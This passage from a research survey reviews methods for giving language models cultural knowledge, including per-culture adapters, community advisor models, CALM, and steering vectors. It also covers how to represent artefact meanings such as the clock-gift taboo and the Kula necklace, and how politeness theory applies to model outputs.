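1. The developer names the cultures and tasks and supplies some unlabelled examples of each task.
2. GPT-4o writes web searches. Some concern the task, such as "Spanish cultural expressions of negative stance in social media", and others concern the culture in general.
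3. A search program retrieves the top pages from Google, and GPT-4o summarises them.
4. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the format of the task, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. This gives about 1,000 examples per culture.
5. A LoRA adapter for each culture learns from that culture's examples.
6. When a request arrives, a "router" decides which adapter to switch on. The router is just the original model with a prompt asking it to name the most relevant culture. If it answers "Others", no adapter is used.

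The main test used Llama-3.1-8B on two detection tasks in each of five cultures. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two tasks. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of texts that should have been flagged that the model did flag), and equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). "Expanded survey" is CultureLLM's method of rewording survey questions, and the prompt is the anthropological one that asks the model to consider insiders' and outsiders' views.

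| Method | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.97 | 48.18 | 29.96 | 48.39 | 44.14 |
| Anthropological prompt | 56.34 | 49.33 | 27.63 | 52.60 | 57.42 |
| Fine-tuned on the task's own data | 45.05 | 48.28 | 30.76 | 55.14 | 46.83 |
| Survey, one culture | 42.95 | 49.16 | 23.04 | 49.79 | 52.61 |
| Survey, all five cultures | 37.59 | 48.32 | 23.62 | 45.44 | 44.48 |
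| Expanded survey, one culture | 49.73 | 46.30 | 31.78 | 53.39 | 58.52 |
| Expanded survey, all five cultures | 56.64 | 49.33 | 36.44 | 50.62 | 57.88 |
| CultureManager | 57.18 | 51.53 | 49.57 | 54.71 | 61.69 |

The gap between values and tasks is clearest in the Chinese results. Training on Chinese survey answers lowered the average score on the two tasks, detecting gender bias and detecting spam, from 29.96 to 23.04, while CultureManager raised it to 49.57. On gender bias, CultureManager scored 35.63, but the standard deviation over five runs was 14.89, and training on the expanded survey from all five cultures did just as well (35.54). CultureManager's clear advantage was on spam, where it scored 63.51 and the original model scored 43.25.

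Spam detection is an odd test of cultural knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it has less to do with culture than the other tasks do. The absolute score is also unimpressive. Of the 1,000 Chinese messages, 482 were spam, so a program that called every message spam would have a precision of 48.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 65. That would beat every method in the comparison, assuming that the researchers calculated F1 for the spam class alone, as a score of zero on another task suggests. The improvement may therefore come more from flagging more messages than from understanding Chinese culture.

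Prompting alone sometimes did better than CultureManager. It scored 76.15 on offensive Arabic, compared with CultureManager's 69.39, and 55.52 on Spanish stereotypes, compared with 51.35. It also scored higher on offensive Arabic with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, by 81.75 to 79.33. But the same prompt was unreliable on other tasks, scoring zero on Chinese gender bias with the smaller model and on Bengali threats with the larger one. It makes sense for a developer to try a prompt first, but they would have to test it separately on every task.

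The evidence that training on several cultures causes interference between them is mixed. With plain survey answers, adding data from the other cultures lowered the score for four of the five cultures. With the expanded survey, adding it raised the Arabic, Bengali and Chinese scores, so the extra data seems to have helped more than the conflicts hurt. Training one model on all of CultureManager's data caused a larger drop, but that data also mixed tasks, so some of the interference may have been between tasks.

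Training on broad values also helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on survey answers and then on the task examples, it did better than with either kind of data alone in four of the five cultures. On CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, a model trained on the expanded survey from all cultures scored slightly higher than CultureManager for Spain (68.15 against 66.66) and almost the same for China.

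The router chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. However, the five cultures use five different languages, so the router could usually identify the culture from the language. It would be harder to route a request in English from someone living in Shanghai, or to distinguish Mexico from Spain. The system also cannot combine adapters when a request involves two cultures, such as a message from a Turkish employee to a German manager.

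No human checked the synthetic examples. One of them, labelled as true, states that in German corporate culture "rules and regulations are strictly followed". An adapter trained on many such examples may learn the stereotypes along with the task.

### Small models that advise a larger one

In *CultureManager*'s design the adapter changes the responder. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) keeps the responder unchanged and trains several small "community" models to write comments for it. The researchers made each one by fine-tuning Mistral-7B with LoRA on text from one community. The responder can then use the comments in three ways, depending on what the user needs:

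- To cover a range of views, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
- To answer from a particular perspective, it picks the comment that best reflects that perspective and answers with its help.
- To reflect how a population divides, it works out its answer separately with each comment, and the system averages the results according to each community's size.

Suppose one community makes up 60% of a population and another 40%. If the responder puts the probability of "yes" at 90% after reading the first comment and 20% after reading the second, the combined probability is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20, or 62%. The combined probability reflects the disagreement between the communities, which a single majority answer would leave out.

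The six communities in the main experiments were left-, centre- and right-leaning American news and social media, so the results are better evidence about political views than about cultures. When ChatGPT had to answer survey questions about American opinion for a given social group, the method raised its accuracy from 53.1% to 56.4%. The gain was larger for a small Llama model, which scored 50.8% with the method and 45.6% with the best alternative.

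A developer can add a community later by training one more small model, and the first two modes work even with a commercial model whose parameters are private. This is possible because the responder generally follows the comments faithfully, so it will probably also repeat a community model's mistakes.

### Giving culture its own place in the network

A network represents each piece of text as lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it updates layer by layer. Cao, Chen and Hershcovich (2024), in *Bridging Cultural Nuances in Dialogue Agents through Cultural Value Surveys*, added cultural information to these hidden states. They collected English subtitles from films and television made in 13 countries and labelled each dialogue with the country's six Hofstede scores (35, 67, 66, 65, 83 and 40 for Germany). One model learned to estimate the scores from five lines of dialogue. A second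 model, which predicted the next three lines, attached these estimates to its hidden states at every layer.

Cao and colleagues found that the cultural scores brought the predictions closer to the real dialogue. But every German film has the same six scores, whether it is a medieval drama or a modern comedy, so they may work mainly as a country label. The scores might make a reply more deferential, but they cannot represent specific norms, such as the Chinese taboo against giving a clock as a gift.

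*CALM* (January 2026) has a far more elaborate design, built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It first separates each text into three streams:

- **Task meaning** is what the text says and what the user wants done with it.
- **Explicit concepts** are visible cultural markers, such as idioms, honorifics and titles. The model learns this stream by restoring markers that the researchers have hidden.
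- **Latent signals** are features such as tone, formality and indirectness. The model learns these by classifying the style and values of sentences, with rough cultural labels inferred from language, region or community.

A contrastive loss then organises the two cultural streams. It rewards the model for giving similar representations to texts from the same culture and different ones to texts from different cultures:

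loss = −ln[e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a text and another from the same culture with a similar meaning, and each s⁻ is its similarity to a text from a different culture. The constant τ, set at 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the only s⁻ is 0.7, the loss is about 0.21. If the two values are swapped, the loss rises to 1.64. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

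Next, the model groups the features in each stream and links the groups, for instance connecting a polite tone with honorifics. It passes the result to twelve small networks, called "experts", arranged in three pools. The pools are meant to handle contextuality (how much a speaker leaves unsaid), interpersonality (how people manage relationships) and normativity (what people's values make acceptable). Each expert scores the inputs and processes those with the highest scores. The researchers call the combined output the model's cultural identity.

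The last part is a self-correction loop. A small network uses the identity to write a prompt, which might begin "In a hierarchical society, it is customary to...". The model produces an answer, and another component estimates the cultural identity that the answer reflects. If the estimate differs too much from the original identity, the model revises the identity and tries again.

### What CALM's results show

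In the CultureAtlas test, models judge whether cultural statements are true. CALM reached an F1 of 89.1, compared with 73.7 for Vicuna-13B and 93.1 for GPT-4. It matched hate speech judgements from five English-speaking countries better than GPT-4 did (83.7% against 78.2%). It scored 85.3 on stereotype detection, compared with 82.8 for BERT, a far smaller model from 2018.

The tests omit the most important comparison, which is with Qwen3-32B itself, either plain or with ordinary fine-tuning. Without it, they can't separate the effect of CALM's design from the ability of a strong recent model. The researchers attribute the improvement to the design and not to size, but their results suggest that size matters a great deal. CALM's F1 on CultureAtlas rose from 76.8 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 81.2 with the 14-billion version and 89.1 with the 32-billion version.

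They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version of CALM | F1 on CultureAtlas |
|---|---|
| Complete | 89.1 |
| Without latent signals | 87.8 |
| Without explicit concepts | 87.1 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 86.9 |
| Without the self-correction loop | 85.3 |
| One ordinary network in place of the experts | 83.5 |
| All experts in one undivided pool | 82.9 |
| Without the whole stage that links and routes features | 80.1 |

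Every part of CALM seems to help, though the smallest differences warrant caution. Its reported precision of 93.6 and recall of 87.7 would ordinarily give an F1 of about 90.6, but the reported F1 is 89.1. That gap is larger than the effect of removing the latent signals.

These results don't show that the parts perform the functions they are named for. With one undivided pool, the experts did slightly worse than having no experts, so dividing them evidently mattered. But the researchers did not compare their three pools with three arbitrary ones, which might have worked equally well. They expect training signals from tasks such as politeness classification and taboo detection to make the pools specialise, but none of the four reported benchmarks tests politeness or taboos. A better check would be to change only the politeness of a sentence and see whether the interpersonality experts respond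 more than the others.

The same doubt applies to the latent signals. The cultural labels come from language, region and community, so the stream could learn to recognise where a text comes from without representing its tone. In a test of whether a model's representations revealed the original language of translated sentences, CALM scored 8.0%, lower than all seven models it was compared with. Its representations of values don't seem to depend much on traces of translation, which counts against the simplest version of this doubt.

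All four benchmarks involve classifying texts or comparing representations. CALM might correctly classify a refusal as rude and still be unable to write the engineer a polite one.

### Finding and steering cultural knowledge

Other researchers look for cultural knowledge that a model already has. They usually switch off selected neurons, the individual units of the network, and see which abilities decline. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with six models. It found "culture-general" neurons whose removal significantly lowered scores on cultural tests but had little effect on general language tests. It also found neurons tied to particular cultures, and switching these off damaged knowledge of those cultures and related ones.

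Researchers disagree about which layers hold this knowledge. The neuron-level analysis found it in the early and middle layers. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found culture neurons mostly in later layers, and reported that about 57% of them were separate from the neurons for language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) likewise found that steering towards a local culture worked best in later layers. Early layers may recall facts about a culture while later ones apply them to the answer, but differences in the studies' methods and data could be enough to explain the disagreement.

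Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its parameters. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical method. The researchers pair one dilemma with two responses at opposite ends of a cultural value, and record the hidden states for each. The average difference between the two is a steering vector, *v*. While the model answers a new request, they add the vector to the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer:

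h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. The pairs never mention a country, so the vector should represent the value itself rather than the model's associations with a country such as Japan.

Veselovsky and colleagues took the hidden states for prompts that included a statement like "I live in Turkey" and subtracted the hidden states for prompts that named no country. The resulting vectors also worked on tasks other than the ones they came from, which suggests that models have a fairly general mechanism for adapting to a place. A "universal" vector, averaged over the other cultures, was less effective than the culture's own vector.

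Steering has had modest results so far. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) used language vectors to bring out cultural knowledge. The largest gain for any locale was 1.5 percentage points, and some settings made the model worse. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used one vector per country as a baseline. It suggests that a single fixed direction fits poorly when the target has six attributes that vary with the scenario, though it says a better search for the direction might help. *YaPO* (2026) learns its vectors through training instead of averaging, and restricts each to a few features. Across fifteen cultural contexts, including some that share a language, it consistently narrowed the gap between prompts that name the user's culture and prompts that only hint at it.

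Steering and naming a country in the prompt both draw only on what the model has already learned, so neither can supply a missing norm.

### What training can erase

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing the CulturePark models on 21 kinds of reasoning and language problem, with 100 examples of each. The models generally did as well as the original GPT-3.5 or better. In the NORMCRAFT experiments, however, the fine-tuned responder became worse at answering in the required format.

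Conversely, ordinary training can make a model forget cultural knowledge. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* found that models fine-tuned on general language tasks lost cultural understanding more easily when the training changed parts of the network with many culture-general neurons than when it changed parts without them. A developer who adapts a model for customer service could therefore make it less culturally competent without noticing. Leaving those parts unchanged may prevent some of this loss, but researchers don't yet agree on where to look for them.

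Adapters limit the risk but don't remove it. Switching an adapter off restores the original model exactly, but while the Turkish adapter is on, the model may be worse at arithmetic or at questions about Germany. Zhang and colleagues tested CultureManager only on cultural tasks.

### Inspection, updating and cost

Suppose a developer discovers that the system gives bad advice about clocks. The table compares what it would take to find and correct the error.

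| Method | What people can inspect | How to correct one norm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms in the prompt | The norm itself | Edit the text | A longer prompt for every request |
| Training on text or dialogue | The training data, but not what the model learned from it | Change the data and train again | Generating and checking the data |
| One adapter per culture | The same, for one culture at a time | Retrain one adapter | Data and an adapter for each culture, and a router |
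| Community models | The comments they write | Retrain one small model | Several extra model calls per request |
| CALM | The prompt it writes for itself | Retrain, with uncertain effects on other parts | Training a complex system; over 67 GB of memory to run it |
| Steering vector | The prompts used to build it | Probably impossible for a single norm | Very little, but it needs access to hidden states |

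Training makes the most sense for a narrow task that a system repeats many times, such as moderating posts in one language. The developer can measure errors on such a task, and the savings on prompts add up. Training makes less sense for etiquette, whose many norms depend on the situation and may need correcting one at a time.

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whose developers publish the parameters. Users of the leading commercial models usually can't attach their own adapters or add steering vectors, so they are limited to prompts, retrieval and advice from a second model. Larger models may also need less cultural training. Without any, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.11 on the two Arabic tasks, well above the 57.18 that the 8-billion version reached with CultureManager. On the Bengali tasks, however, the larger model scored only 33.01 without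 cultural training and 50.73 with CultureManager.

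## Representing what artefacts mean

A developer can add "do not give clocks" to a norm bank, and a model that reads it will probably keep the clock out of the engineer's message. But the rule leaves out most of what the clock means. Nobody minds the clock that already hangs in the colleague's kitchen, but a clock that a guest gives at a housewarming is a bad omen. The occasion, the giver and the receiver change the meaning, even though the clock's name, material and origin stay the same. The omen also depends on wordplay with a history that both people know.

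### A necklace and what it stands for

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Kula Ring, a famous case from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. People from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, crossed dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands. The objects had no obvious use, and according to the paper, people never wore them. Malinowski wrote that the necklaces travelled round the ring of islands in one direction and the armbands in the other, so a man received one kind in return for the other and later passed it on.

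Theories of signs help to separate what an observer can see in such a necklace from what a participant knows about it. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, recommend several to people who test vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three levels:

- **Form.** The necklace is a string of shell discs.
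- **Reference.** It is one particular necklace, which its holder received from a particular partner, so it is also evidence that an exchange took place.
- **Shared symbolic idea.** Among people who take part in the Kula, it stands for achievement and social standing.

A photograph can record an artefact's form, and a good catalogue entry can cover its reference, but the symbolic idea exists only for people who share it. Peirce's definition of a sign includes the person to whom it means something. Stine and Deitrick (2025) make this point central to their account of computer models in *The Differential Meaning of Models*.

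The French critic Roland Barthes made a simpler distinction between denotation, what something literally shows, and connotation, the associations it carries. In a pasta advertisement he discussed, the tomatoes, net bag and colours denote shopping and connote Italianness. The Kula object denotes a shell necklace to almost anyone. It connotes success to a Kula partner, but a museum visitor who has never heard of the exchange may think only vaguely of faraway islands.

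The anthropologist Clifford Geertz's thick description requires more than either scheme. "Islanders sail to their neighbours and swap necklaces for armbands" is a thin description, and adding the number of necklaces would not make it thick. A thick description explains why a sensible person would risk drowning for an object he will soon give away. Kommers and colleagues compare an observer who misses this to someone who values a Super Bowl trophy by how much soup it holds.

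### Writing the necklace as a record

The entry might be written as the triple "Kula necklace → symbolises → social standing". This is accurate, but the same could be said of an expensive watch. The triple omits the voyage, the partner and the obligation to pass the necklace on, so a model could infer that a tourist who buys one gains standing in the Trobriands. It also omits who made the claim, a European visitor in the early twentieth century. More triples could add these details one at a time, but the necklace has its meaning only when they occur together.

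*Marriage is a Peach and a Chalice* (Sartini, van Erp and Gangemi, 2021) presents a better format for recording symbols. Each record links one symbol to at least one meaning, one context and one source. An owl, for example, means death in Hindu, Japanese and Mayan contexts but a helpful spirit in a Siberian one. The format can also record a symbol in a special situation, such as a bloodstone placed in a glass of water during a drought. "A necklace given to a Kula partner" could therefore have its own record, but the giver and receiver would appear only as words in a label, so software could not search for them separately.

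Sartini and colleagues filled this format with 41,416 records, 37,647 of them from one dictionary of symbols. They checked 112 records by hand and found the conversion about 97% accurate, but the dictionary itself could still be wrong. The peach in their title shows why the source field matters. They give it as the Chinese symbol of marriage but cite a book on Japanese mythology and art. Copyright kept the dictionary's records out of the public version, which contains less than a tenth of the collection.

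Larger databases had hardly begun to record symbolism. When Sartini and colleagues counted, Wikidata, which volunteers edit, had more than half a million links between artworks and the things they depict, but only 313 of those links included a note on what the thing symbolised.

Structured records make some new questions possible. Sartini and colleagues listed the meanings of a white rose, then looked up the colours of other symbols with the same meanings. White was especially common among symbols of purity and innocence, which suggests that the colour contributes to the meaning. However, they left context out of the query. White is a colour of mourning in parts of East Asia, so the pooled result could mislead someone choosing flowers for a host there.

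### Modelling as interpretation

Sartini and colleagues chose to store conventional meanings and leave out interpretation. In *Semiotic Complexity and Its Epistemological Implications for Modeling Culture*, Stine and Deitrick (2026, first appeared in 2025) argue that interpretation is unavoidable. They describe modelling as translation from culture into mathematics and back. Translating "hello" into Mandarin is easy to check, but translating the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* into English requires choices that reasonable translators make differently. These translations differ in semiotic complexity, their term for how much a meaning varies with the interpreter's perspective.

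They illustrate it with two text classifiers. One separates English from Mandarin, and the other separates religious text from everything else. If the training labels count a prayer to a deity as religious but not a sports fan's pre-match rituals, the second classifier contains a theory of religion that emphasises gods over ritual. High accuracy would show only that it reproduces the labels, and a researcher who holds a different theory could use it without noticing the conflict.

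Stine and Deitrick recommend that researchers state their theory and compare several models, each coherent in itself, that disagree with one another. Their 2025 paper offers a way to make the comparison. If *R*[*a*] is a model's numerical representation of symbol *a*, then the model's reading of a set of symbols is the collection of distances

*d*(*R*[*a*], *R*[*b*]) for every pair of symbols *a* and *b*

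Suppose "owl" is 0.2 from "death" and 0.7 from "wisdom" in one model, but 0.6 and 0.3 in another. These distances represent two different readings of the owl, and nobody has to declare either correct. But they don't show why owls suggest death or who makes that association.

This argument is persuasive for religion and for the *Zhuangzi*, but it can be taken too far. The claim that clocks are a traditional lucky present at Shanghai housewarmings is wrong, and calling it another perspective would not help the engineer. Even when an object has no single correct meaning, researchers can ask people which meanings they recognise.

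Kommers and colleagues also object to reducing context to a list of variables. They say that country, language and ethnicity are not enough, and neither is a set of norms, preferences or taboos. This criticism applies to most of the collections that developers now use. Kommers and colleagues are still optimistic about language models, because models can now do part of the work of writing and comparing thick descriptions. Until recently only trained people could do this, so nobody could do it for millions of cases.

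Kommers and colleagues' main proposal builds on qualitative coding, in which a researcher defines a theme in words and then scores how strongly it appears in each text, for example from 0 to 3. An expert normally has to write a new coding scheme for every study. Kommers and colleagues want models to write the scheme as well as apply it. Professional coders would code some of the same material as a check. Given thousands of accounts of gift-giving, a model might propose themes such as repayment, rivalry and affection, then mark where each occurs.

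The proposal starts from the claim that meaning is not a metric but, awkwardly, ends with scores. Developers could avoid this by storing the written interpretations along with the numbers. Kommers and colleagues report no experiment, and they list serious objections themselves. The system might capture something narrow and present it as the real meaning. If it worked well, a government could use it to interpret people's private lives. Recording a practice might also change it, by pressing people to fit the categories. One political objection is that powerful institutions would probably not use the technology well. Kommers and colleagues reply that political solutions need the technology first, which does little to reassure people whose messages such a system might read.

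### Why few datasets cover artefact meaning

In their survey of culturally aware NLP, Liu and colleagues list 19 papers with resources for norms and morals but only six for artefacts. They suggest that tasks involving artefacts are hard to design because such tasks usually test another element of culture as well. Translating a novel, for instance, also tests concepts, because names work differently across cultures.

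ArtELingo, a collection of artworks with captions and emotion labels in several languages, presents the same difficulty. Researchers use it to test whether models can predict emotional responses across cultures. The input is art, but the labels record people's perceptions of it, which Liu and colleagues treat as reflecting values. They therefore list both ArtELingo papers under values as well as artefacts.

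ArtELingo covers what a work evokes, which is part of an artefact's meaning, but an emotion label captures little of this. Two people might both feel sad at a painting of white flowers, one because the flowers are wilting and the other because they suggest a funeral. A developer who kept only the labels would miss this difference, so it makes sense to keep the captions too.

Image datasets have a related gap. Yadav and colleagues examined questions about a Philippine rice cake in CVQA, a test of cultural knowledge about images. The questions covered the cake's name and when people usually sell it, but not whether it has religious significance, who makes or eats it, or whether people usually make it at home. Yadav and colleagues took the missing questions from the study of material culture, which has detailed checklists for describing objects in use.

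### What a description keeps of an object

Descriptions by vision-language models already appear in catalogues and search results, and developers use them to train other models. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, tested how much of a particular object survives in such text:

1. Five models described 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. They worked from photographs and catalogue metadata.
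2. An image generator drew a picture from each description without seeing the object.
3. GPT-4.1-mini received only the picture and named the culture that the object came from.
4. A model judge compared this answer with the museum's record.

As a control, GPT-4.1-mini also named the culture from the original photographs. The table covers the 230 objects for which the researchers also put the museum's own description through the same steps. "Lost" means that GPT-4.1-mini got the culture right from the photograph but not from the generated picture, and "gained" means the reverse. All figures are percentages.

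| Source of the picture | Culture correct | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 53.0 | – | – |
| Museum description | 52.2 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Model descriptions (range over five models) | 52.6–57.8 | 9.1–11.7 | 10.9–15.2 |

Across all 374 objects, GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for 54.6% to 59.1% of the pictures generated from the models' descriptions, compared with 52.1% of the photographs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions make objects seem more typical of their culture.

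Other explanations are possible, because some descriptions named the culture outright and so gave the image generator a hint that the photograph lacked. GPT-4.1-mini was both the recogniser and one of the five describers, and it scored highest with its own descriptions. The improvement over the photographs was statistically clear for only two of the five models.

Jiang and colleagues also say that generated pictures lose almost all of what identifies a particular object. The recogniser named a specific object in 0.49% of generated pictures, compared with 2.67% of photographs. But 2.67% is only ten objects, so the recogniser rarely named one even from photographs.

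The text gives better evidence. When a language model read the descriptions, it claimed to recognise a specific object from 32.6% of the museum's descriptions and from 7.8% to 13.0% of each model's. Even so, only 22 of the 75 claims based on museum text matched the catalogue.

One of the worked cases is a piece of Chinese calligraphy whose title refers to poems about plum blossom and bamboo. A model's description focused on the plants and their association with moral character, whereas human readers concentrated on the writing and the seals. The association is real, but it explains little about this object. A database that listed only "plum blossom → virtue" would encourage the same mistake.

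The test cannot measure most of what Geertz wanted from a description. If a curator explains who gave an object to whom and why, the generated picture will hardly change, so the explanation will not raise the score. The American objects show the limit of judging by appearance. Museums recorded 99 of the 100 as American, but GPT-4.1-mini identified only 25% of the photographs as American, and Jiang and colleagues say that it interpreted many of these works in terms of European styles. A chair in a European style can be American because of where and for whom it was made.

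### The morals that models draw from stories

Stories offer a more direct test of meaning, because readers can state the lesson they take from one. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people read each version and each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

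Wu and Piper scored how similar the morals were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For the same story, morals from people reading in different languages averaged 0.42, and those from people reading in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. By this measure, morals varied much more between individual readers than between language groups. With three readers per version, the study could easily have missed subtler cultural differences.

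A moral written by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash was closer to a person's moral than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

Some of this uniformity is expected, because the comparison is between one model and many people. People in the same language group agreed only slightly more than people in different groups, so most of the variety that the models lacked was probably between individuals. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models flatten cultures than it first appears, but it is a stronger reason not to store only one meaning per story for each country.

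In more than 2,100 comparisons covering five of the stories, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even though they slightly favoured human morals from their own language group over those from elsewhere. A polished, general moral can please almost everyone without representing how any particular group reads the story, so a developer who chose stored readings by vote might end up with only morals of that kind.

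The models also kept to familiar values. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with Schwartz's ten basic values. It judged that 35.9% of the human morals expressed none of these values, compared with only 2.6% of the models' morals. With Gemini as the labeller, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The two labellers disagree too much for either set of percentages to be reliable, but both found that the human morals fell outside the ten values more often. One German-language reader of a Korean novel gave its moral as "Fate takes strange paths", while GPT-4o's morals for it included lessons about love and self-sacrifice. A database organised by values would have no obvious place for the moral about fate, unlike the one about self-sacrifice.

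These results partly support Stine and Deitrick, since asking one model to answer as 14 nationalities did not produce readings as varied as people's. But adding a second model might not help much, because GPT-4o and Gemini both stayed close to the average human answer, and models trained on similar text may well share a perspective.

### Puns and paintings

Models have had trouble with puns like the one behind the clock taboo. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions about symbols, from circuit diagrams to emoji. In the emoji tasks, a model must work out the word or idiom that a row of emoji represents. GPT-4o had an F1 of 55.8 on English words and 35.2 on English idioms. Its accuracy was 3.3% on four-character Chinese idioms and 5.0% on longer ones. The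 English and Chinese scores use different measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One row shows a smiling face, a light bulb and a prohibition sign, and the answer is "not the brightest bulb". The model answered "bright idea", which ignores the sign and reverses the meaning. In a Chinese puzzle, a bucket (*tǒng*) stands for the similar-sounding *tóng* ("same"). Models often identified individual characters but failed to recover the whole idiom.

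These puzzles only partly test artefact meaning, because a bucket is not a symbol of sameness in China. A model can also learn the clock taboo from the many websites that explain it, without being able to decode the pun. Weakness at decoding puns matters more for wordplay that few people have written about. Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*VULCA-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed resource on symbolism in art. It pairs 7,410 images from eight traditions with critiques by specialists, in Chinese and English. The critiques have five layers: what is visible, technique, symbolism, history and philosophy. A model might recognise the flowers and the ink wash in a painting of plum blossom but miss that the blossom symbolises resilience. The layers follow the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who distinguished between describing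 forms, recognising conventional symbols and interpreting the worldview behind a work.

In pilot tests, models did consistently worse on the upper three layers than on the lower two. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models did well on Western festivals but failed on less represented traditions. The specialists agreed fairly closely on the upper layers, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72. But this measures whether they agreed that a critique covered a topic such as symbolism, so two critics could score as agreeing perfectly while giving the plum blossom different meanings. The collection is also uneven, with Western and Chinese art making up 82% of it.

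### Formats that could hold more of the meaning

Developers can store more than a bare triple in several ways, which differ in what they preserve and who has to do the work.

| Format | What it preserves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several attributed readings | Disagreement, and who holds each view | Interviews or surveys in each group, with dates and sources |
| Contextual note | Occasion, roles and history together | People who know the practice, and room in the prompt |
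| Image–text pairs | The link between a visible detail and its meaning | Image rights, specialists and pictures of objects in use |
| Responses from several groups | What a work evokes in different viewers | Many viewers, with their explanations as well as their labels |
| Distances from several models | Differences between models' readings | Access to the models, and people to explain the differences |

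For advice about gifts, attributed readings are probably the best place to start. A record should describe the act of giving, because the clock alone has no unlucky meaning. An entry could look like this (the contents are illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | A guest gives a wall clock to a host |
| Main reading | An ill omen, because the phrase sounds like one for attending a dying relative |
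| Who holds it | Many Mandarin speakers, with survey figures by age and region if available |
| When it matters most | The receiver is elderly, or senior to the giver |
| Other readings | A practical present, or a joke between close friends |
| When it does not apply | People buy a clock for themselves |
| Source | Interviews, with the date and the speakers' backgrounds |

This is longer than a norm in most norm banks, but a model could use it to advise someone whose friend has asked for a clock. The fields also make missing information obvious. They would suit the Kula necklace less well, because its meaning depends on a chain of past and future exchanges that no fixed set of fields can cover in advance. A few paragraphs of context would work better, and Poulenard and colleagues' results with Latin American articles suggest that plain text keeps information that triples lose.

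Models could draft such notes from interviews or ethnographies, as Kommers and colleagues hope, but the drafts would need careful checking. Polytropos and the story morals both suggest that models tend to produce typical content, and a long, fluent note about "respect for tradition" can be as thin as a triple. An editor can test a note by changing the name of the object or the group. If the note would still be true, it has not recorded what this object means to these people.

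Image–text pairs are most useful when an artefact's meaning depends on a visible detail, such as the colour of a garment or the way someone wears it. A museum photograph against a plain background seldom shows how people wear a garment. For a wedding dress, a developer would want pictures of the ceremony, captions by people who attended it and permission from the people in the pictures.

A developer could test a record in any format by changing one circumstance at a time. A model might receive the same record with three requests: a clock for the user's own kitchen, a clock that a friend has asked for and a clock for an elderly neighbour. If it warns against all three, it has learned only to treat clocks as bad, regardless of the circumstances.

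## Representing politeness, indirectness and other pragmatic features

Once the engineer in Shanghai has chosen a gift other than a clock, she still has to word her message. A norm bank may include a rule that she should decline politely, but the rule doesn't specify what to write. Linguists have several theories of how people turn such rules into sentences, and AI researchers have used these theories to write prompts and score the results.

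### Speech acts, face and context

A speech act is something a person does by speaking or writing, such as requesting, refusing, apologising or thanking. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) describe speech acts as small units that exist in every language but that each culture words differently. The idea separates what a speaker wants to do, such as refuse, from how they word it.

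The best-known theory of how people soften speech acts comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They start from "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to protect. People want others to approve of them, and they also want freedom from imposition. Refusals and requests threaten these wants, so speakers soften them according to how serious the threat is:

weight of the threat = distance + power + imposition

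The weight of a speech act is the sum of distance, power and imposition. Distance is how little the speaker and hearer know each other, power is the hearer's power over the speaker, and imposition is how much the act asks of the hearer by local standards. As the weight rises, speakers move from plain statements to friendly or deferential softening, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing. If each factor runs from 1 to 5, asking a close workmate for a pen might weigh 1 + 1 + 1, or 3, while asking a distant director to move a deadline might weigh 4 + 5 + 4, or 13.

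In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the anthropologist Edward T. Hall drew a different distinction, between high-context communication, where much of the meaning lies in the setting and in what people already know about each other, and low-context communication, where most of it is in the words. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a coworker who asks whether a report will be ready by five. An American might answer "no", while a Japanese employee might signal doubt by answering "It is possible", which sounds like agreement when translated literally.

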